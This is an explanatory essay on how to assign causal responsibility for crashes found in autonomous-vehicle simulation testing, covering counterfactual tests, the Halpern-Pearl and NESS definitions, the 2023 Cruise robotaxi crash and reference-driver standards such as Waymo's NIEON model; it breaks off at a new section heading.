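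PS can be undefined in software testing. If the software always takes 1.5 s to react, for example, no run has X = 0. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the PS of a loan applicant Bob's gender is undefined because no woman with bad credit ever gets the loan in the model. Sufficiency as defined at the start of this part avoids the problem because the tester starts from a run in which the violation occurred and changes the other agents.

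All of this assumes that a context determines the outcome. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies systems that remain random even after everything else is fixed. If such a system has no hidden variables, PN is P(Y = 0 | X = 0), the share of runs without the cause that end safely. In the cut-in set that would be 0.61 instead of 0.45. The figures differ because a crash is evidence of a small gap, and a tester who treats each run as a fresh draw instead of keeping the gap fixed discards that evidence. Where the randomness is irreducible, a tester can estimate PN from repeated runs with reference behaviour alone.

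### Four runs

Together, the two tests require three counterfactual runs in addition to the recorded one. The first replaces S's conduct with reference behaviour, the second replaces the other agents' conduct, and the third replaces both. The verdict depends on which runs still contain the violation.

| S replaced | Others replaced | Both replaced | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | Violation | No violation | S alone |
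| Violation | No violation | No violation | Others alone |
| No violation | No violation | No violation | Joint |
| Violation | Violation | No violation | Overdetermined |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Nobody |

Replacing S shows whether its conduct was necessary. Replacing the others shows both whether their conduct was necessary and whether S's conduct was sufficient, since S is then the only agent misbehaving. Without the run that replaces everyone, the last two rows would look the same.

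"Nobody" means that the violation was built into the scenario. If a fuzzer puts a pedestrian 10 m in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car reaches that spot in half a second, and neither a good driver nor a good pedestrian could do much to prevent the collision.

Three further patterns are possible, in which the violation occurs when everyone shows reference behaviour but disappears when only one side does. For example, two cars might each have a sensible way to avoid the other, but steer into the same space if both try it. These patterns don't support a verdict, because the reference behaviours conflict.

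For the cut-ins, the reference conduct is a 1.0 s reaction for S and staying in lane for A. With an 8 m gap, replacing either car's conduct prevents the crash, as does replacing both, so the verdict is "joint". With a 4 m gap, S still hits A with the reference reaction, but keeping A in its lane prevents the crash, so the verdict is "others alone". Gaps of up to 7.1 m give "others alone", and those above 7.1 m and up to 9.6 m give "joint". The position-based label from the previous section put S at fault in both crashes.

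If A moves in correctly, 34.6 m ahead of S, and S does nothing for 7 s, S hits A because it needs 5 × 7 + 2.1 = 37.1 m. Replacing A's conduct with the reference behaviour changes nothing, because A already behaved that way, so the verdict falls on S alone.

In the blocked crossing case, replacing either S or A alone leaves the other in the way. Only replacing both clears the crossing, so the violation is overdetermined.

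Re-running only the episodes with violations adds little testing time. Three more runs for each of DoppelTest's 165 violations would have added about five hours to the 240 hours of testing.

### Too many causes, or none

The but-for test counts many things as causes. S would also have missed A if it had left the depot a minute later, or if nobody had built the road. Comparing conduct with a reference driver's removes most of these, since a reference driver would also leave on time and use the road. But several agents can depart from the reference in one episode, and each departure may be necessary for the crash. The verdict "joint" then covers very different crashes. S had 1.02 s to start braking with a gap of 7.2 m and 1.48 s with a gap of 9.5 m, yet the four runs give the same verdict for both.

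Overdetermination has the opposite effect. On the crossing, neither S nor A is a but-for cause of the blockage, so a test team that relied on necessity alone would excuse both. Courts have faced the same problem when two negligently started fires merged and burned down a house, and they held both fire-starters responsible. Legal scholars have proposed the NESS test, which combines necessity and sufficiency. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Stopping on the crossing passes because that stop alone was enough to block the crossing.

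The set-based definition of Aryan and colleagues catches the crossing too, but only if the model treats A as a component. The set containing both S and A then satisfies all three conditions. They suggest, however, placing the actions of third parties among the background conditions, and they note that no component is liable when such outside factors alone would cause the failure. With A in the background, A's stop alone blocks the crossing, and S escapes. A supplier's engineers might accept that result, but for a safety test it hides a car that stops where it shouldn't. (The Halpern-Pearl definition deals with overdetermination by testing under altered circumstances, and with preemption, in which one cause acts before a waiting second one can.)

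A verdict also depends on how the tester words the violation. In the variant with B close behind, changing "S collides with A" to "S collides with any vehicle" changes the verdict from joint to others alone. This is because S could prevent only the first violation by braking in time, while keeping A in its lane would prevent both. In the crossing scenario, changing "the crossing is blocked" to "S is standing on the crossing" changes the verdict from overdetermined to S alone.

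The wording of a violation can also leave out its severity. At a gap of 6 m, S hits A after 1.2 s at the full closing speed of 5 m/s, before S has begun to brake. With a 1.0 s reaction, S would have braked over the last metre and hit A at about 3.6 m/s. The slow reaction made no difference if the violation is defined as "collision", but it did if the violation is "collision above 4 m/s". It is sensible to settle the wording before looking at the results, and to test each harm that matters separately.

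### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A real crash in San Francisco shows why this separation matters. A Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away from a traffic light side by side. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

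Cruise (2024) released a technical review of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent, attached to a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent analysed the impact and the later movement separately, using recorded data and calculations instead of simulated re-runs. Its timeline counts from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (9.7 m/s) |
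| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is 6.55 m from the point of contact and travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s) |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s) |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The verdict on the impact depends on how quickly the reference driver reacts. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided all contact only by requesting the brakes at least 0.78 s before impact, which was the moment she landed. Human drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 s to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. The verdict is therefore "others alone" if the reference is that human driver, and narrowly "joint" if it is a machine that requests the brakes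 instantly.

Exponent's summary goes further and suggests that the crash may have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. That seems inconsistent with Exponent's own calculation, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the crash.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) examines the robotaxi's earlier behaviour. The pedestrian spent 2.6 s crossing the robotaxi's lane, while the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph (2.5 to 6 m/s) because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed. If the reference driver had held 5.5 mph until she was clear and then accelerated as the robotaxi did, a rough calculation from the published speeds puts that driver about 21 m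 from the point of contact when she landed. Stopping would have taken about 17 m, even with a 1.6 s reaction time. The impact is therefore attributable to both the robotaxi and the other agents if the counterfactual changes the robotaxi's policy from the start of the crossing, but only to the other agents if it changes just the final reaction. Koopman criticises the review for shifting between standards of comparison, which is a fair complaint given how much the choice affects the verdict.

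The dragging is easier to judge. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Replacing the robotaxi's conduct with that of such a driver therefore prevents the dragging. Replacing the Nissan driver's conduct also prevents it, because the pedestrian would never have been under the robotaxi. The verdict over the whole episode is therefore joint. But if the counterfactual begins at the robotaxi's first stop, the verdict is S alone, because nothing the others could have done from then on would have kept the robotaxi still. The later start is more useful to an engineer because it isolates the decision to move.

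Quinn Emanuel's report states that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan driver, and adds that this is only part of the story. Koopman calls the but-for statement narrowly true. It holds for both the impact and the dragging, but it does not exclude other but-for causes, such as the robotaxi's decision to pull over.

Exponent's account of that decision resembles the braking-system example. The collision detector wrongly registered a side impact, which triggered a manoeuvre to pull over instead of an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map made the position seem unacceptable. Correcting either fault would apparently have kept the car still, so each is a but-for cause. Exponent calls the detector's error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, although the but-for test cannot rank them.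 The software had also repeatedly stopped classifying the pedestrian as a person. Exponent ruled this out as a factor in the dragging because the car responds the same way after hitting anything that is not a vehicle, so this defect, like the faulty control unit, made no difference to the outcome.

### Finding the faulty component automatically

Exponent's review took weeks of expert work. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to automate such analysis for simulated failures. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* describes their tool, which replaces parts of the driving software and runs the scenario again. The tool substitutes ideal messages from the simulator for a component's own, because deleting them would leave the next component without input. The simulator has every object's current position and future path, so it can stand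 in for perception, prediction and localisation. For control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path.

Nobody has a perfect planner to use as a substitute, so the tool first idealises the other components together. If the violation persists, it attributes the fault to planning and picks out the first planned path that breaks a driving rule. If the violation disappears, the tool idealises those components one at a time until replacing one prevents the violation. A binary search then finds the last message from that component that could have prevented the violation if it had been correct. Because two runs of the same scenario never match exactly, the tool pairs messages across runs by the car's position, speed and acceleration.

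Wan and colleagues tested the tool on Apollo with eight real bugs and a set of faults they had inserted. It identified the right component every time. It also identified the right message for all eight real bugs and for every inserted fault except one in the control component, where it succeeded in 80% of cases. Each real bug took at most 17.2 minutes, whereas an experienced researcher might spend half a day or more on one recorded drive.

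The perfect score on real bugs is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that always answered "planning" would have named the right component for seven of the eight, though it could not have found the message. The inserted faults test the method better, but each run contained only one.

The rule for planning also assumes that the car could have avoided the violation. In the 4 m cut-in, perfect perception, prediction and control do not prevent the crash, so the tool would attribute it to planning, even though a reference driver would also have hit A. A tester should therefore make the four runs first and look for a faulty component only if they show that S was a cause. Ideal substitutes are also stricter than the specifications Aryan and colleagues use. If a run ends in a collision only because of a sensor error within the permitted tolerance, the search will identify perception as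 the cause even though it met its specification.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their tool assumes a single faulty component. They defend this with figures from Waymo, whose cars drove up to 18,000 miles between human takeovers. If a given fault appears less than once in 18,000 miles, two independent faults should almost never coincide. But faults may not be independent. A scene that confuses perception may well be hard for prediction too, and testing tools deliberately look for hard scenes. The dragging in San Francisco involved two faults, and correcting either one seems to have been enough to prevent it. In such a case, the tool would report whichever fault it tried first. If each of two faults would have caused the crash by itself, no single substitution prevents it, and the search ends without finding a component.

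## The Halpern-Pearl definition of actual cause

The but-for test fails under preemption as well as overdetermination. Philosophers usually illustrate preemption with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, and her throw is therefore not a but-for cause. Most people would still say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

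Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles such cases by applying the but-for test under special circumstances. They updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), theirs is still the most influential account of actual causation, although new proposals and counterexamples keep appearing and some authors have given up looking for a single definition. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) sets out all three versions for use with fault trees, the diagrams safety engineers use to trace a system failure to failures of its parts.

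### The modified definition

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the latest and simplest version of the definition. It sets three conditions for conduct to be an actual cause of a violation. First, the conduct and the violation must both have occurred. Second, there must be alternative conduct that would have prevented the violation, if necessary with chosen other variables held at their actual values. Third, no part of the conduct may meet the first two conditions by itself.

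Let X be the variable or group of variables describing the conduct, x its actual value, u the context and V the violation.

- **AC1.** X = x and V = 1 in context u.
- **AC2.** There are an alternative value x′ and a set W of other variables, with actual values w, such that V = 0 in context u with X = x′ and W = w.
- **AC3.** No smaller group of variables within X satisfies AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so any single variable that passes that test is also an actual cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

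The set W solves the rock-throwing case. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we take it away, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whichever facts we hold fixed.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) use a lending example to defend holding facts fixed, which can look like a trick for getting the right answer. An applicant's gender might affect a loan decision both through salary and through a prejudice about who repays. An analyst who wants only the effect through salary varies gender while holding the applicant's perceived reliability fixed. More generally, Halpern and Pass treat an actual cause as a but-for cause given some other true fact.

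### Late braking with a car close behind

In the variant of the running example with a third car, A cuts in 8 m ahead of S while B follows S so closely that timely braking by S would have led B to hit it. Let the violation be "S is in a collision". The model has six variables:

- K is 1 if A cuts in.
- R is the reaction time of S.
- F is 1 if B follows too closely.
- HA is 1 if S hits A.
- HB is 1 if B runs into S before S has hit anything.
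- C is 1 if S is in a collision.

The context sets K = 1, R = 1.5 and F = 1. The other three equations are

HA = 1 if K = 1 and 5R + 2.1 ≥ 8, otherwise 0
HB = 1 if K = 1, F = 1 and 5R + 2.1 < 8, otherwise 0
C = max(HA, HB)

| Run | R | HA | HB | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1.5 s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Timely reaction | 1.0 s | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Timely reaction, HB held at 0 | 1.0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

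The but-for test compares only the top two rows, and it shows no difference because S has a collision in both, though not the same one. AC2 also permits comparison with the bottom row, because B did not in fact strike S first. In that row S has no collision, so the late reaction is an actual cause.

B's close following is not a cause. If B had kept its distance, S would still have reacted late and hit A, whichever other variables are held at their recorded values. A's cut-in is a but-for cause, so it is also an actual cause. The four-run method from the previous section gave "others alone" for this wording of the violation and "joint" for "S collides with A". Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, both S and A are causes with either wording.

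### The blocked crossing

The four runs showed that the crossing is clear only if both cars drive on. Changing only S's stop therefore doesn't clear it, even with A's stop held at its recorded value, so S's stop is not a cause on its own. Neither is A's. The pair satisfies AC2 with nothing held fixed, and it satisfies AC3 because neither stop satisfies AC2 alone. The actual cause is therefore "S stopped and A stopped", the same pair that the set-based test of Aryan and colleagues finds if A counts as a component.

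Halpern calls each stop *part of a cause* and notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one. A tester should therefore count parts as well as whole causes, because looking only for agents that are causes by themselves would clear both cars again.

The modified definition distinguishes the narrow crossing, which either car can block alone, from a wider one that two cars can block only together. On the wider crossing, each stop would be a but-for cause and so a cause in its own right.

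### The original and updated versions

In the 2001 and 2005 versions, the tester may set the variables in W to values they did not have. In the crossing example, the tester can suppose that A drove on. The crossing is then blocked if S stops and clear if S doesn't, so S's stop is a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, so is A's stop.

Without a limit on this freedom, Billy's throw would count as a cause once we supposed that Suzy had not thrown. Both earlier versions therefore add a sufficiency condition. With the suspected conduct at its actual value, the violation must still occur under the supposed circumstances, even if the tester resets any of the variables outside W to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition. If we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and reset "Billy's rock hits the bottle" to its actual value (no), the bottle stays whole although Billy throws. B's close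 following fails in the same way once we reset HB to 0.

The updated version, in *Causes and Explanations*, also requires the violation to persist if the tester imposes only some of the supposed values and leaves the rest alone. Mark Hopkins and Pearl had found a case that required this change. One man loads another's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. The original version makes the loader a cause of the death, because the prisoner's life would depend on the loading if the second man had fired and the third had not. For the loader to be a cause under the updated version, the prisoner must also die if the gun is loaded and only the third man's shot is removed. The prisoner survives in that situation, so the loader is not a cause.

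The modified definition needs no sufficiency condition because every variable in W keeps its actual value. Restoring the original conduct therefore reproduces the recorded run, including the violation.

Halpern's Theorem 2.3 shows that if X = x is part of a cause under the modified definition, it is a cause under both earlier ones. The main step of the proof is to show that if S and A form a joint cause, S is a cause in the older sense. The supposed circumstances are the alternative conduct for A, together with whatever the joint test held fixed. Changing S as well removes the violation, because the joint test makes the same changes. Keeping S as it was must leave the violation in place, since otherwise changing A alone would have removed it and the pair would not have been minimal.

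The converse is false. Halpern gives the example of a lamp controlled by three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, which lights if at least two switches match. One switch is at 1 and two are at −1. Under both earlier versions, the switch at 1 is a cause of the lamp being lit, because moving it could have turned the lamp off if one of the others had also been at 1. The modified version does not allow that hypothetical change to the other switch, so the switch at 1 is not a cause.

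| Conduct | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| S reacts late, B close behind | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| B follows S too closely | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| S stops on the crossing | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| The odd switch on the lamp | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

*Causes and Explanations* contains an early argument against the restriction to actual values. It argues that some causes can be identified only by setting other variables to values they did not actually have, and gives the example of two arsonists, either of whose matches alone would have burned down the forest. The modified version counts each arsonist as part of a cause, which seems an adequate answer as long as being only a part is not taken to excuse either of them.

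### The NESS test

Tort lawyers separately reached a similar idea with the NESS (*necessary element of a sufficient set*) test, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described and Richard Wright developed. Every event in the set must actually have occurred.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as "sufficient". Consider the set "A cut in and B followed too closely". Given those two events, S was bound to collide, either with A if it braked late or with B if it braked in time. Without B's close following, S could have braked safely, so the set would no longer be sufficient. B therefore passes the test, although it played no part in the crash that occurred. Halpern raises the same problem with a case of Wright's, in which one person poisons a victim's tea and another shoots the victim dead before the poison works. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if the victim was still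 alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that poisoning and drinking the tea seem sufficient for death without that condition.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) repairs the test by defining sufficiency within a causal model. A set of events is *strongly sufficient* if it guarantees the outcome in every context, even after the analyst fixes any other variables at their actual values. The cut-in and B's close following are not strongly sufficient together, because S can brake in time and avoid every collision once "B did not strike S first" is fixed. The set "A cut in and S took 1.5 s to react" is strongly sufficient, and would not be without the slow reaction. Under the repaired test, S and A are therefore causes of the crash and B is not, as under the Halpern-Pearl definition.

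Under this version of NESS, a cause is always a single event, so its result for the crossing matches that of the two earlier versions of Halpern-Pearl, though results can differ in other cases. Halpern imagines an election that officials would call off in bad weather. The weather is fine, and one vote decides the result. No set of votes guarantees a winner in every context, because bad weather would cancel the election, so no vote counts as a cause, which seems wrong. To fix this, Halpern requires sufficiency only across a chosen range of contexts. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) goes further towards merging the two approaches by adding a counterfactual condition to a formal version of Wright's test.

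### Dependence on the variables

All these verdicts depend on the model. If the tester leaves HA and HB out of the close-following case, the only remaining rule is that S crashes if it reacts late, if B is too close, or both. This is the same equation as in the blocked crossing. The late reaction is then only part of a cause, and B's close following is the other part. Halpern observes that a model can settle a case of preemption only if it has a variable whose value depends on which cause was at work. Lawyers supply such a variable when they show which side of the body a bullet entered.

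Extra variables can also change the verdict on the crossing. Suppose the log has a field for "A blocks the crossing alone", which is 0 in the recorded run because S is there too. The model then computes the blockage from the stop by S and this field. If the field is held at 0 and S drives on, the crossing counts as clear, so the stop by S is now a full cause and the stop by A is not part of any cause. A programmer could produce this result unintentionally by checking the position of S first and recording A only when S was absent.

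Halpern defends such changes by arguing that a modeller who includes a variable for how the outcome came about presumably cares how it came about. That is reasonable for a philosopher building a model by hand, but less so for a test team whose variables come from whatever the simulator logs. It would help if the log recorded each contact and each agent's position separately, in the same way for every agent, and if the team settled on the model before seeing the violations.

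The definition also assumes that no variable affects itself through a loop, but cars continually respond to one another. *Causes and Explanations* suggests time-stamping the variables, so that A's speed at one moment affects S at the next. This removes the loops, but sequential games, in which agents choose moves in reply to each other, remain a problem for the definition.

### Superhuman alternatives

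AC2 requires only that *some* alternative removes the violation. When A cuts in 4 m ahead of S, a reaction time of 0.3 s would have prevented the crash. If R can take that value, the actual reaction time of 1.5 s is a but-for cause of a crash that no human driver could have avoided. If R can go no lower than 0.8 s, S would need a gap of at least 6.1 m to avoid the crash, so its reaction time is not a cause.

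The same issue arises in a pollution case that Halpern takes from Wright. One defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. Under the updated definition, the smaller discharge is not a cause if the first defendant could only have discharged 15 units or none, but it is a cause if the first defendant could also have discharged 4 units, for example. Halpern suggests that each variable's range should reflect the options that party actually had, so the variable for a defendant with only an on-off switch would have two values. The modified definition removes some of this sensitivity because it tests the smaller discharge without supposing that the first defendant discharged 4 units.

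The range of behaviour allowed for the suspect still matters. S's real options include any reaction time that its sensors, computer and brakes allow, which might well be as short as 0.3 s. A tester who considers that too strict has to restrict the range to some reference behaviour, which the formal definition does not supply. The four-run method makes this restriction from the start.

### Identical equations and different judgements

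The earlier versions also have what Halpern regards as a serious defect. In his example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the cup anyway, and the victim survives. Survival requires that there is no poison, or that there is an antidote, or both. The crossing has the same equation, so any definition that relies on equations alone must treat the two cases alike. Yet few people would say that the antidote saved a victim whom nobody had poisoned. The modified definition weakens this result by making the antidote only part of a cause, but it also makes the stop by S only part of a cause.

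Halpern fixes this by adding *normality*, an ordering of possible situations by how typical or proper they are. A counterfactual situation can then establish causation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A clear crossing is more normal than a blocked one, so S and A remain parts of a cause. The antidote does not count as a cause, because implicating it would require imagining a cup with poison and no antidote, which is not as normal as the actual cup.

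In the 2008 paper, each situation has a numerical rank, and a cup with only poison has the same rank as a cup with only antidote. With these ranks, the bodyguard would still count as a cause, which contradicts the paper's own conclusion. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern instead uses an ordering in which two situations can be incomparable, which gives the intended answer.

Normality also limits which omissions count as causes. If a hospital has 100 doctors and a patient's assigned doctor forgets to treat him, the other 99 have not treated him either. Only the assigned doctor would normally have treated him, so only that doctor's omission is a cause. Large traffic simulations need a similar restriction, since almost any nearby car could have prevented the cut-in by blocking A.

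The normality ordering may give the modeller too much freedom. Halpern concedes that anyone can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual situation above all the alternatives. But modellers can draw on legal standards and on research into causal judgement, which has found that people treat as normal what happens often, what moral rules require and what convention prescribes. For example, a seat belt that is weaker than the legal standard can be a cause of a death, but if the belt meets the standard and breaks under extreme force, a court would blame the circumstances of the accident.

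These sources of normality can conflict in a safety test. Suppose S takes 1.5 s to react in every run. If we based the normality ordering on frequency, a 1.0 s reaction would be abnormal for S, and we would excuse the defect because it is so consistent. A written standard, like the one for seat belts, avoids this.

Moral norms have difficulties too. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, compares two stories with the same equations. In the first, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. In the second, a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. Each trainee naturally seems to have caused the outcome, but to show this we must imagine that neither the trainee nor the supervisor acted. Morally, their doing nothing is better than the shooting but worse than the successful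 operation, so under a moral ordering the trainee assassin is a cause of death but the trainee surgeon is not a cause of survival. Beckers uses the example against a series of definitions by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, but it seems to apply to Halpern's ordering as well.

### The cost of deciding

Finding an actual cause can take a lot of computation because the tester must search for a suitable set W. The table gives the problem's complexity class for each version of the definition. The results for the updated version come from *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014), and those for the modified version come from Halpern.

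| Version | Deciding whether a group of variables is a cause | Deciding whether one variable is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Causes are always single variables | Σ₂ᴾ-complete; NP-complete if every variable has two values |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |

NP contains problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, although finding one may be slow. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Under the modified definition, checking AC2 for a proposed set W and alternative x′ requires solving the equations only once. D₁ᴾ adds the opposite kind of task, here showing that no smaller group would suffice. Σ₂ᴾ is a level higher because even checking a proposed solution requires a search. The older versions reach this level because their sufficiency condition must hold for every way of resetting the remaining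 variables. D₂ᴾ combines a Σ₂ᴾ search with the matching minimality check.

These are worst cases, and the close-following model has only four variables apart from R and C, which gives 16 sets of variables to hold fixed. But the number of sets doubles with each added variable, reaching 1,024 with ten variables and about a million with twenty. If each set required a new simulation at DoppelTest's average of 35.94 s, testing one alternative for one violation would take about 10 hours with ten variables and more than 14 months with twenty.

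Extracting a small set of equations from the recorded run and searching those takes far less computation. The tester can also restrict the search in advance. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* uses the modified definition with one list of variables that may be causes and another of variables that may be held fixed. For a crash, the second list could be limited to contacts between vehicles, which would have been enough to find the cause in the close-following case.

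### Should the test charge S?

Even if the late reaction was an actual cause, a test team might hesitate to count the close-following crash against S, because reacting in time would not have kept S out of a collision. The run that establishes causation is also odd, because S brakes promptly and B is too close to stop, yet B doesn't hit S. Under a strict ordering of normality, that run may not be admissible. The modified definition would then need a run in which S reacts in time and B also keeps its distance. That would make the late reaction and the close following joint parts of the cause, even though B did nothing in the crash. The updated definition handles this case better because it can suppose that B kept its distance and still count S, but not B, as a cause.

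A well-known railway example strengthens the case for excusing S. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives just as it would have on the left-hand track. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. If we treat B's close following as part of the background, S is in a collision either way, because a late reaction sends S into A and a timely one leads B to run into S. The equations are then the same as for the switch. Beckers reports wide disagreement over whether such simple models represent the stories properly, and notes that Andreas and Günther changed their own account of what separates switches from preemption. A test team should therefore not expect intuition to settle whether to excuse S.

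Suppose S had reacted in 1.0 s and B had run into it. If we hold "S did not hit A" fixed and switch S to a late reaction, that collision disappears, so the timely reaction would also count as a cause and S would be charged whatever it did. Limiting the alternatives to reference behaviour prevents this.

The argument for charging S is that its slow reaction caused the crash that occurred, and B's position had no effect on it. Suppose S hits A in 100 identical cut-ins at 8 m, with B close behind in 30 of them. The slow reaction is a cause in 70 runs under the but-for test and in all 100 under the Halpern-Pearl definition. A faster reaction would prevent 70 collisions, so 70 is the right count for predicting the benefit of a repair. For a test meant to find defects, 100 is the better count, because S made the same mistake in every run, and excusing it in 30 would make its record depend on whether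 B was close behind. After the repair, B would run into S in those 30 runs, but none of these collisions would count against S if alternatives are limited to reference behaviour.

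## Choosing the behaviour to compare against

"S could have avoided the crash" is true or false only once someone specifies the behaviour that would replace S's own. When A cuts in 8 m ahead, a substitute that brakes after 1.0 s avoids the crash, but one that brakes after 1.3 s does not. The recording doesn't contain either reaction time, so the tester has to choose one, and that choice reflects a judgement about what a driving system ought to be able to do.

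### The candidates

The most demanding substitute is anything the vehicle could physically have done, such as the superhuman 0.3 s response considered earlier. It is too strict for judging S, but if even the fastest possible response fails, we can conclude that no improvement to S's reactions would have prevented the crash.

Comparing S with its own specification shows what the engineers built wrongly, which is why Aryan and colleagues use this comparison to divide liability. It cannot reveal a mistake in the specification itself. If the specification allows S 1.5 s to react, a reaction that takes 1.5 s never counts as a cause, even if it is too slow.

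Comparing against an earlier version of the software shows what an update changed. Suppose the previous release reacted in 1.1 s. It would have needed 7.6 m and avoided hitting A at the 8 m gap, so the update caused the crash. But if the old release also took 1.5 s, this comparison would not count the crash against the new release, even though both share the defect.

The remaining candidates are human drivers, who differ a good deal. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, arrange several of them on a scale. The drivers in actual fatal crashes, many of whom the police reported as impaired, are at the bottom. The average response of drivers in general comes next. Someone who always responded that well would probably crash much less than the average person, whose attention comes and goes. A sober driver who is always watching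 the hazard ranks higher, and the physical limits of perception and braking are above that.

Lawmakers have tended to choose a good driver over an average one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase leaves the reaction time open. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, uses nearly the same phrase as a fallback for situations without a specific rule. For cut-ins it has a formula. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision, measured as the other car enters the lane, is more than

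v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed in m/s and 6 is the braking in m/s². The rule applies if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s.

In the running example the closing speed is 5 m/s, so the limit is about 0.77 s, or a gap of 3.8 m. The 4 m cut-in leaves 0.8 s, so by this formula S should have avoided the crash, even though a driver with a 1.0 s reaction time, counted from A's entry into the lane, could not have. Adding the 0.72 s of visible drift to the formula's 0.35 s gives 1.07 s, which is close to the driver's 1.0 s, so the two standards differ mainly in the point from which reaction time is counted.

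### An attentive driver: the NIEON model

Scanlon and colleagues, who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, object to fixed reaction times partly because there is no general rule for when to start counting. How quickly people respond and how sharply they brake also depend on how the danger develops. Waymo's alternative is a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", which works out a response time for each situation.

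The model treats a response as a change of belief. For example, a driver first believes that the car in front will keep its speed. Surprising evidence then builds up until the driver believes that the car is braking hard. For each scenario, an analyst follows written guidelines to mark when the surprising evidence starts and ends. This interval is the *ramp-up time*. A statistical model that Waymo fitted to recordings of real driving converts the ramp-up time into a response time. A danger that emerges gradually therefore gets a longer response time than an abrupt one.

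Once the modelled driver responds, its deceleration rises at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². Braking from a closing speed of 5 m/s takes about 2.2 m, almost the same as the 2.1 m that S needs at a steady 6 m/s², because the gradual start offsets the harder braking later. The researchers also simulate braking while swerving left or right, and discard any swerves that leave the road or hit a kerb or sign.

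NIEON uses a single response time for each scenario, although real attentive drivers' response times vary. When the model avoids a crash by a few centimetres, many of those drivers would have crashed, and a tester who records only "avoided" loses that information.

NIEON also leaves out what Scanlon and colleagues call *conflict avoidance*, the ordinary careful driving that keeps a car out of trouble, such as keeping a safe gap, obeying the speed limit and allowing for what might be hidden from view. (They place Responsibility-Sensitive Safety under this heading.) NIEON covers only *collision avoidance*, the urgent braking or steering that follows once a conflict has begun. Until then, its car has the same speed and position as the tested system's car.

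The stated reason is to isolate one skill, the emergency response. If the modelled driver also controlled the approach, it might arrive at a different speed or never meet the conflict, leaving no emergency response to compare. This is sound experimental practice, and the result is easy to interpret as long as readers don't treat it as an assessment of the whole drive.

### Reconstructed fatal crashes

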